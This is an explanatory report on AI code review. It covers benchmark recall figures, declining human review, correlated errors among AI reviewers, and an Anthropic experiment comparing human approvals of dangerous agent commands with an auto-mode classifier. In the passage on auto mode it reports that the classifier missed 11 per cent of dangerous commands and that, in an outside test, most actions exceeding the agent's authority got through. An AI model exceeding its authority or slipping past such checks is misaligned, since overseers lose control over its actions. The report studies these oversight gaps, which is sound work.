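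The adopted AI suggestions also added an average of 0.24 lines of code each, compared with 0.09 for human suggestions. They slightly increased cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through a piece of code, while human suggestions slightly reduced it. Only nine of the 111 measures differed significantly, and the differences are tiny for any single suggestion. Some growth is to be expected from a tool that looks for forgotten cases, since handling a case takes more code than ignoring it. But the extra code could become a burden over thousands of automatic fixes.

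*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to whole pull requests. It tests optimistic vendor claims, such as Qodo's report that 80 per cent of pull requests receive no human comments when AI review is on. The data, presented at that year's Mining Software Repositories conference, covers 3,109 pull requests from projects that use coding agents. The paper compares those that had received comments but no formal decision.

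| Who reviewed | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI agents | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues attribute much of the difference to noise. For the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that projects closed without merging, they calculated a signal ratio, the share of comments that raised a serious issue such as a crash, a security hole or a design problem. The ratio was 30 per cent or less in 59 of the 98. Twelve of the 13 tools averaged below 60 per cent.

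The evidence for noise as the cause is weak, because the study doesn't give the signal ratio for merged pull requests, which might have been just as noisy. It seems at least as likely that maintainers comment on changes they might want and leave the rest to the bots. In that case, the human comments are missing because maintainers had little interest in the changes.

The ratio is also rough. The researchers identified serious comments mainly by keywords, so a comment that a refund goes to the wrong card could count as noise if it contained none of those keywords. The tool with the most cases, GitHub's Advanced Security bot, largely passes on warnings from rule-based scanning, so its results are weak evidence about language models.

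A project can merge a defective change or abandon a correct one, so neither field study shows how many defects the AI reviewers missed. To measure that, researchers need changes with known defects.

### Benchmarks with known defects

AI reviewers can be tested on whether they identify the same problems that human reviewers complained about. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026) used this method and found that tools including Claude Code and Codex identified only about 40 per cent of the human complaints. But human comments are a questionable standard, because reviewers raise matters of taste and overlook real bugs. A tool that found a serious bug everyone had missed would get no credit for it.

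In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs that developers later fixed. They took fixes from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, and traced the corrected lines back to the pull request that had last changed them before the fix. AI reviewers then examined that pull request, and AI judges decided whether any comment identified the known bug.

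On 174 tasks, the best systems found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, had high precision but low recall. The judges rated 78 per cent of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1 per cent of the known bugs. A team that judged the tool by the usefulness of its comments would rate it highly despite the bugs it missed.

The low scores partly reflect the models tested, the strongest of which was GPT-5.2. They may also reflect errors in the answer key, because the pull request that last changed a line isn't always the one that introduced the bug. It may only have renamed a variable there. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) traced bugs similarly but then had an AI model check each match, which removed 37 per cent of the matches. CR-Bench has no such step, so some of its tasks may require a reviewer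 to find a bug in a change that didn't cause it.

Yang and colleagues' own benchmark, CRBugBench, is the most informative general test so far. Its 1,000 public tasks come from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers pointed out half of the bugs, and the developers who wrote the code fixed them before the merge. The other half got into the product and were fixed later. The AI reviewer receives the change, its description and the repository as it stood at the time, with no hint that there is a bug. It ranks its findings by severity, and three AI judges vote on whether any of the top five describes the known bug. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and found that 37 were real and possible to detect.

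| Model | Found, of bugs that people caught before the merge | Found, of bugs that people caught only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |

Opus 5 found 71.9 per cent of the bugs overall, compared with 47.7 per cent for Opus 4.6, which is only five months older. Its result on the later bugs is more impressive, because it found almost two-thirds of them after they had got past whatever review the projects gave them. A reviewer with the same overall recall would miss 56 of the 200 defects in the shop's 1,000 changes.

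The average review by Opus 5 cost $2.97, less than the $15 to $25 that Anthropic quotes for Code Review. The benchmark didn't include Code Review, so its more expensive reviews may be better. But when Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 sol several agents, recall rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points and the cost nearly quadrupled. Asking the same model for more comprehensive findings raised recall by 5.3 points and left the cost about the same.

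That last result matters for how a team configures a tool that approves changes. The standard prompt encourages models to report only important findings, and Opus 4.8 left out real bugs to keep its reviews short. With the more comprehensive prompt, it posted nearly five findings per review instead of nearly three, and its recall rose by 5.8 points. Opus 5 gained almost nothing from the more comprehensive prompt, probably because it already reported about six findings per review.

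Across all runs, the agents opened the file with the bug 95.6 per cent of the time but identified the bug only 56.2 per cent of the time. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only 8 per cent running code. They did worse on large changes and much better when the bug was visible in the diff. Some also relied on what the author had written about the code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because the comment beside it and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

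The researchers also built 800 tasks from two large private repositories at one company, and recall on these was up to 25.5 points lower than on the public tasks. Only 22.8 per cent of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1 per cent of the public ones, but this difference explains just a fifth of the gap in recall. Memory might explain some of the rest, since the models may have seen the public projects and their later fixes during training but can't have seen the private code. A company that wants AI to approve changes to its private code should expect recall closer to the lower figures.

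### Security flaws

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SecPRBench, the most rigorous test of security review. It is built from 265 historical changes to nine widely used programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL. For most of these changes, the researchers ran the same attack on three versions of the program, and the attack had to fail before the change, work after it, and fail again once the flaw was repaired. This is much stronger evidence than tracing lines of code, because it shows that the change itself made the attack possible.

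Eight models then reviewed the changes. Flagging the right line wasn't enough for a model to get credit; it had to explain the cause of the flaw.

| Model | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% |

The differences among the top four are too small to be significant. All eight models missed 23 of the flaws. On average they found nearly three-quarters of the memory errors but only about half of the logic errors. This is a concern for a business like the shop, where a security flaw is more likely to be a missing permission check than a misused pointer.

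In 68 per cent of the misses, the model reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. For example, a nine-line change to the data-transfer tool curl left the program pointing at memory it had already released. All eight models commented on the file, but four said the program failed to release the memory, which is nearly the opposite mistake. A human security engineer might start from the wrong explanation and still find the flaw, but an agent that automatically fixes each finding could follow the explanation, close the thread and leave the flaw in place.

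The tools and instructions used with a model can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall by 8.3 points, mostly because more reviews ended with no findings. Anthropic's Defending Code, a set of tools and instructions for security work, raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but typically cost about ten times as much.

SecPRBench doesn't measure precision, but it shows what the models reported after the flaw was fixed. Grok 4.6's average number of findings fell by only 4 per cent. Some of the remaining findings may describe other real problems, so they can't all be assumed to be false alarms. But if Grok were the reviewer, a rule that approves a change only when the reviewer finds nothing would hardly distinguish the dangerous version from the repaired one. To be useful for approval, a reviewer needs both high recall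 and the ability to recognise safe code.

Results from Airbnb are less encouraging. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, collected security flaws that outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's own engineers had found in the company's code. An AI tool suggested which pull request had introduced each flaw, and one of the two researchers confirmed 40 of these matches by hand. Three models then reviewed these pull requests with the same prompt that Airbnb uses in production. Separately, the models audited the repository as it stood just before each of 49 flaws was fixed.

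| Model | Found when reviewing the pull request | Found when auditing the repository |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

The pull request prompt instructs the model that missing a theoretical problem is better than making noise, and to leave out any finding it holds with less than 0.7 confidence. The audit prompt calls for a more thorough search and includes examples of typical flaws. The two tests also use different sets of flaws, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, but the models clearly searched harder in the audit. For 12 of the 40 changes in the pull request test, Opus 4.7 looked only at the diff, opened no files, and reported no problems.

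Most of those 12 were small changes, such as a one-line parameter edit, a new feature flag or a change to a settings file. Many triage schemes would put such changes in their lowest tier, where an AI review may be the only review. If the AI reviewer also checks harmless-looking diffs less closely, a dangerous change that looks harmless gets very little scrutiny.

The test had only 40 cases, so GPT-5.5's true recall could be from about 38 to 67 per cent. All three models are also older than the leaders in SecPRBench. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri left out flaws that took more than one change to create, such as vulnerable code that one pull request adds behind a feature flag and a later one turns on. A reviewer that looks at one change at a time would probably find these flaws even harder to detect.

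### More than fifty rounds overnight

Benchmarks normally give a reviewer one attempt at each change, but a pull request for an internal command-line tool at Anthropic showed how much one attempt can miss. Claude reviewed the change, an agent fixed the problems it found, and Claude reviewed it again. The cycle had run more than fifty times by morning.

@IT reports that the Claude Code team then traced the history of the lines that Claude had kept flagging. About 59 per cent of them had been there at the first review. Claude had been finding a few more old problems in each round, so its earlier passes were incomplete. The other 41 per cent must have been newer, and presumably came from the fixes, which gave the reviewer fresh code to object to. (These are shares of the flagged lines, so they don't mean that a single pass finds 41 per cent of the defects.)

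Coding agents make such loops more likely because they tend to act on every comment, even petty ones that a human author would ignore or dispute. Each new commit can then trigger another review.

Repeating a review finds more bugs, though with diminishing returns. In CRBugBench, combining five separate reviews by GPT-5.6 sol raised its recall from 65.6 to 70.4 per cent for bugs that people caught before the merge, and from 49.0 to 53.6 per cent for bugs found later. The combined reviews cost more than five times as much as a single review.

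After the overnight loop, the Claude Code team changed its rules for repeat reviews so that the reviews would settle sooner. It also tracks both recall and the number of review rounds a pull request needs.

| Anthropic's internal pull requests | Before the new rules | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passed after one round of review and fixes | 65% | 78% |
| Needed five or more rounds | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Average number of reviews before passing | 2.08 | 1.32 |

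Fewer review rounds save time and money, but they aren't evidence that Claude finds more defects. A review can finish sooner because the reviewer finds more on the first pass or because it reports less on later ones. Suppose a change has ten defects and the reviewer finds three new ones per pass. If every pass covers the whole change, the reviewer needs four passes to report all ten. If a new rule limits later passes to checking the fixes, the change can clear review after one round with seven defects still in it. The average number of rounds would fall just as it would for a reviewer that found all ten at once.

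As with the team's revert figures, a different mix of changes or better coding models could also explain part of the improvement.

The team's written priorities put catching bugs ahead of reducing rounds, so it presumably wouldn't accept a large loss of recall to save time. It can check for such a loss directly with its daily test set. If the reviewer still catches as many of the known bugs under the current limit on rounds as it did under the old rules, the team has cut rounds without missing more defects of that kind.

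## What human reviewers still catch and understand

An AI reviewer that misses a quarter of the bugs in a benchmark may still do better than the person it replaces. How much a team loses by letting it approve changes depends on how carefully people reviewed them before.

### How much human review remains

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the recorded reviews of 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in popular open-source projects, using the public AIDev dataset. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, 23 per cent had reviews only from AI agents, and people visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16 per cent.

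These figures probably make human review look rarer than it is. The researchers counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer had read the whole change and approved it. The totals also don't separate merged changes from those nobody wanted.

AI authorship may not be the cause either. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in 30.1 per cent of those from agents and 30.8 per cent of those from people. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed style check, compared with 1.6 per cent on people's pull requests.

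*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a business software company's internal records to show how review changed among 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Most of the researchers work at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged, and the company reached it ten months later.

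| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the decline was in reviews with comments. The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the decline doesn't mean that reviewers had become lazier. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Because there were more reviewers, people probably commented on more changes in total, but the number of changes grew much faster.

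The share of changes that developers reverted fell slightly over the same period. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. A growing number of safe changes could hide new problems, as with the Claude Code team's figures, though that explanation fits less well here because the added pull requests were larger and included proportionally more features and bug fixes. Either human comments had seldom prevented the mistakes that lead to reverts, or the AI reviewer now prevents them. The researchers caution that these measures miss outages and gradual damage to the code.

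Not all public projects show a decline in human review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 only about 14 per cent had none, the same share as for people's pull requests. However, 40.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests had been examined only by the developer who started the agent. An engineer at the online shop who asks Claude for a cancel button and then reads the result could be counted as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether agents' changes are counted as getting more or less independent review than people's. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

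*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined more than 2,000 repositories, mostly from organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, a rate that stayed close to its early 2024 level throughout the study period. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the review rate dropped below 30 per cent.

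Comments per thousand changed lines, however, had fallen by roughly half since early 2024. Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing as many comments as before, but across more code. This matches what happened at the company He and colleagues studied.

Firms that sell code review tools report similar trends, but their figures deserve less weight. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) found that 62 per cent of approvals in 261 public repositories contained no words, and that the share in the same repositories had risen by about 8.5 percentage points since 2022. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes people about a change before they approve it, so it benefits if customers believe that approvals are careless. The report describes the rate as flat between 2019 and 2022, but its chart for 41 repositories shows a fall from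 56.6 to 50 per cent, then a rise to 63.8. Part of the later increase may therefore be a return to the old level. The report's most striking finding is that 509 approvals arrived faster than anyone could have read the diff, but that is fewer than one for every 150 merged pull requests.

Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. As teams adopted more AI, the pull requests they merged without any review rose by 31.3 per cent. The starting share is not given, so the increase could be from 10 to 13 per cent of pull requests or from 50 to 66.

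Human review was also thin at some companies before they adopted AI reviewers. ITPro reports that only 16 per cent of Anthropic's pull requests used to receive substantive comments from people. After the company introduced its AI reviewer, 54 per cent received such comments.

### Whether people notice a dangerous command

Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so the number of comments doesn't measure how much they catch. Anthropic ran a large experiment on a related task, in which people had to notice that an AI agent was asking permission to do something dangerous.

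Claude Code can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about.

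Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The classifier that allows or blocks commands in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). People refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also reported that the testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the total blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A company deciding whether to keep human approval after an automated check needs this kind of figure, because the human check helps only when it catches something the automated one missed.

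However, approving commands is different from reviewing code. A permission request interrupts someone who is trying to finish a task. It usually concerns a single harmless line, and the same person may see a hundred in a day. A reviewer opens a pull request to judge it, and has a description, a set of tests and perhaps an hour. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs, where a mistake would have little effect on them.

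Anthropic's usage data suggests that how carefully people review depends a great deal on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans. A rejection suggests that the user read the plan, but not necessarily that they found a mistake, since they may simply want something else. The experiment is probably more relevant to an engineer who approves dozens of small AI-written changes a day than to one who spends an afternoon on a new payment system.

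Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The classifier's score also depends heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of an earlier version, in which 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority went through. Those cases required judging how much the user had allowed, which is harder than judging whether a command is destructive.

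Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier would have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is consistent with the experiment if people review a few important actions carefully, because the testers did worst after a long run of routine ones.

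### How people judge AI-written code

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. Experiments on code give mixed evidence of how strong it is. In the largest, Singh and colleagues' experiment with 385 developers, AI labels made no clear difference. Rahman and colleagues report that the developers did accept more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

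This suggests that people approve bad code mainly because it is hard to follow, whoever wrote it. If so, keeping changes small would help more than labelling them. Coding agents are making changes larger. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others.

Labels appeared more useful in smaller experiments. For example, Tang and colleagues told some of their 28 participants that a language model had written the code they were given. Those participants put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures of code repair.

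Developers may judge their own code less well than reviewers do. Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, and those with an early AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Current models write better code, but people could still be overconfident about it. That would be a particular problem for the many pull requests that only the developer who started the agent has examined.

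Making people accountable for their decisions may help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked automated output more and showed less automation bias. This gives some support to requiring a named person to approve every change. But the effect depends on people feeling accountable, and an engineer with forty changes to approve in a morning may not feel accountable for any of them.

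None of these experiments had people and AI reviewers search for the same defects, though CRBugBench comes closest. In that benchmark, Claude Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught, so a person reviewing after it could still find some, but it also found almost two-thirds of the bugs that people had missed. A team with time for only one kind of review should probably choose the model for finding bugs, at least for code like that in the benchmark. Using both would catch more, provided that the team's people read as carefully as the reviewers who caught bugs in the benchmark.

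Reviewers say that they treat AI-written changes with more suspicion, as further answers from Rahman and colleagues' survey show.

| What respondents reported | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly when tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly when they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
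| Check difficult logic by running or inspecting tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Check difficult logic by working through it mentally | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| Check difficult logic by rewriting part of it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

For AI-written changes, respondents were much more likely to say that their own reasoning decides whether they approve, yet less likely to say that they work through the logic in their heads. This may be because they run the code and reason from the results, or because they described how they think they ought to review.

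Records of actual reviews only partly support what survey respondents say. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI-written pull requests drew about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge. Zhong and colleagues found 11.8 per cent more rounds of human review for AI-generated code. But about half of all pull requests at the company in He and colleagues' study were approved without comment, even when AI was writing most of them, so few reviewers can have been asking for the evidence that survey respondents say they want.

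Respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve most often said that the AI lacked the project's context. About 40 per cent of them gave this reason, compared with 29 per cent who mentioned code that looks right but isn't. The shop's voucher problem is an example of missing context, because the refund code can be flawless and still break a promise the shop emailed to its customers.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey to examine when reviewers would accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated tests.

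| Kind of change | Would probably accept a person's | Would probably accept an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Authentication and other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The question about AI always came second and asked specifically about human explanation, so the researchers treat the differences as upper limits. Even so, the kind of change mattered far more than who wrote it. Most reviewers would approve an AI's cleanup with little scrutiny, but hardly any would do the same for a colleague's login code. People already scale their scrutiny to risk even without a policy, which supports triage.

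The largest gap was for restructuring, where the author claims that the code's behaviour won't change. Tests can confirm only part of that claim, so reviewers have to take the author's word for the rest, and they seem unwilling to do so when the author is an AI. Before starting a detailed review of an AI-written change, 41.8 per cent of reviewers also look for evidence that a known person will maintain it.

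Some reviewers also teach less when they review AI-written changes. Among the 195 respondents who gave usable answers about how they communicate, 27.7 per cent described a more direct, checklist-like tone for these changes. Some had stopped writing long explanatory comments because they doubted that anyone would learn from them. One respondent called such reviews "purely transactional". Leaving out explanations is sensible with an agent that won't remember them, but if a junior engineer submitted the agent's work, they lose a chance to learn how refunds work.

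### Whether anyone needs to understand the whole program

The Claude Code team accepts some of this loss. InfoQ reports the team's view that nobody has a complete mental model of Claude Code and nobody needs one. Engineers can ask Claude to explain whichever part they are working on. The team also has a rule, "You land it, you own it", which presumably makes whoever merges a change responsible for it.

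There is a good case for this view, because colleagues leave, forget, or remember code that has since changed, while a model can read the current version and explain it at any hour. It would also make little sense to have every engineer study the refund code in case the one who knows it is on holiday.

claudenews (2026), in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, objects that getting by without a complete model most of the time is different from never needing one. This is an anonymous commentary, but its main point is a serious one. If Claude writes the code and also explains it, the team needs some way to tell when the explanation is wrong. Suppose the shop starts refunding people twice on a Sunday night, and Claude confidently blames the card processor. An engineer who knows the refund code might remember that it retries failed payments and look there first. An engineer who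 has only ever asked Claude may spend an hour on the telephone to the processor while the money goes out.

jbohnslav, in *code review in the age of agents*, adds that Claude Code itself will sometimes be unavailable and that people will have to fix some bugs without it. He agrees that AI tools inspect code line by line more carefully than a busy engineer does, but thinks that someone on the team still needs a mental model of it. Osmani made a similar argument before he co-wrote the Claude Code team's account, warning that responding to emergencies becomes expensive if AI writes the code and nobody can explain it.

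These objections are compatible with the team's claim if "complete" is taken literally, because different people can still understand different parts. The disagreement is over whether people will still understand those parts once they stop reading most changes, and the Claude Code team hasn't shown that they will.

Understanding the code may also matter less than agreeing on what it is for. The engineer ezyang (2025) observes that language models start from nothing each time they run, and argues that a team exists to maintain a shared idea of what the system should do. He would like code review to be reorganised around maintaining that idea. Danjou has largely made this change, as he describes in *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*. He hasn't read a full diff line by line in weeks, and thinks the only thing he can't hand over is what his company knows but never wrote down.

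Danjou's practice works for someone who already knows the company and the code, but it is less clear how the next engineer would learn them. Engineered Intelligence's *The Greenfield Privilege* argues that calls to end code review come from new projects, where nobody is teaching anybody, and from vendors that sell the replacement. The point about vendors is a little unfair, since a vendor can be right, but the point about new projects is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's million-line experiment had no long-established code for newcomers to inherit. O'Reilly suggests moving the teaching elsewhere, such as to shared channels where engineers, product managers and agents argue over a design before anyone builds it. This could spread understanding of the product more widely than review did, though probably not understanding of the code.

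### What experiments have found about understanding

The best measurements concern learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), whose work Bodkin and colleagues cite, ran randomised experiments with developers using an unfamiliar library. Using AI impaired their conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't make them significantly faster. Engineers have to debug in an emergency, so the result supports the critics. But the experiments covered people learning something new over a short period, so they don't show that experienced engineers forget code they already know.

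Evidence on maintaining AI-written code is more reassuring. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which researchers found no penalty when developers took over and changed code that others had written with AI help. People can evidently work on such code without having seen it written. That doesn't mean they understood it equally well, and an experimental task is much smaller than a real payment system.

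Engineers at the AI companies describe a sharper loss of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who says that on some days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, writes that he barely looks at raw code. These are individual accounts, and people who feel in control have less reason to say so.

Agarwal and colleagues collected a broader range of opinion by analysing blog posts and forum threads about code review. They concluded that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the expertise of the people involved and on how the team organises its work. This theory is based on what practitioners believe, so it still needs testing, but it would explain why measurements from different teams disagree.

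Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to check whether people at companies that develop advanced AI understand their own code. Auditors choose a piece of work and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it. These contributors may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer the questions. They pass if every important aspect has at least one person who can explain it, so no individual has to know everything. If they fail, any release that depends on the work stops until they have learned it.

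Auditing a small share of the work can reveal a widespread problem. If contributors would fail on a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5 per cent, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. No company has tried the method yet, and applying it in full to ordinary software would be expensive.

The shop could manage a small version, however, by asking the owners of the refund code once a quarter to explain, without AI, what happens when a customer cancels an order paid partly by voucher. If none of them can answer, requiring their approval for changes to that code will catch few mistakes until one of them learns how it works.

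## Whether an AI reviewer shares the author's blind spots

A team whose people no longer read its code closely can add another AI reviewer for a few dollars per change. But the reviewer helps only if it catches defects that earlier checks missed, and it often runs on the same model that wrote the code. At Anthropic, for example, Claude writes most of the changes, searches them for bugs and votes on the findings.

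### Defects that both reviewers miss

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of all defects. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer also misses a share p of whatever got past the first, so p² of the defects get past both. The correlation r measures how far their misses coincide. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same defects. In general, the second reviewer misses a share p + r(1 − p) of what got past the first. Multiplying that by p gives the share that both miss:

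p² + r·p(1 − p)

In the earlier example, the shop had 200 defects in 1,000 changes. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of defects, one reviewer alone leaves 40. How much a second reviewer reduces that number depends entirely on r.

| Correlation (r) | Share both miss | Defects left, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 8 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 24 |
| 1 | 20% | 40 |

Some tools check findings by voting, which has a similar limit. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, calculates that n correlated votes are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between votes. With r = 0.5, five votes are worth about 1.7 independent votes, and adding more never brings the total above two.

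Voting can also make a blind spot worse. If a single copy confirms only 20 per cent of bugs of a certain kind, a majority of five copies confirms about 6 per cent.

Repeated reviews by one model seem to find mostly the same bugs. In CRBugBench, five reviews by GPT-5.6 sol together found only slightly more bugs than one did. If the misses had been independent, the five would have found more than 99 per cent of the bugs that people had caught before the merge. Some of the shortfall may come from how the researchers combined the reviews, but the model probably misses many of these bugs every time.

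### Programmers who made the same mistakes separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

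Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with only about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

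The students found the same parts of the problem difficult. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Some handled only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, and the student with the most experience of such systems made several of them.

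About half the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest one possible reason: compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes, so the common ones are more likely to survive. The same could happen in code review. Once the author's tests and a first reviewer have removed the easy bugs, those that remain will tend to be hard for the next reviewer too, whether a model or a person.

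Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in their response, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method can still be useful despite the experiment's result. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers and found that combining their versions improved reliability on average. Likewise, a second reviewer with correlated errors can be better than none, though less useful than its own accuracy suggests.

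### How much AI models' mistakes overlap

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

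Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of this. If the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer, and the researchers will count that as a shared error. But later work on AI judges also found shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.56 among the high-accuracy frontier judges it tested. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, including when they came from different makers. With that correlation, the shop's two reviewers would leave 26 defects instead of 8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes and did no better than its best member.

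Finding a bug is a different task from judging an answer, but the evidence from code is similar. In SecPRBench, eight models from five makers all missed the same 23 of 265 security flaws. If their misses had been independent, there would probably have been no flaw that all eight missed. Some of the 23 may be nearly impossible to find from the change alone, but a company that relied on several of these models to approve changes would still let them through.

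Models also tend to write the same kinds of bug. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) tested Claude on 600 programming tasks, chosen because other models had tended to make the same kind of mistake on each. Claude repeated that kind of mistake on 62.8 per cent of them. Some of these tasks may make the mistake likely for people as well as for models.

*Secure Coding with AI* (Belozerov, Barclay and Sami, 2025) is the most direct test of whether models struggle with AI-written code, and it has since passed peer review at *Empirical Software Engineering*. The researchers collected code from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT and confirmed 56 security flaws in it by hand. Of these, 25 were in code that users had supplied and 31 were in code written by AI, nearly all of it by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Three newer models then tried to find and repair the flaws.

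| Model | Found in users' code | Found in AI-written code | Repaired in users' code | Repaired in AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 84% | 88% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 74% | 84% | 74% |
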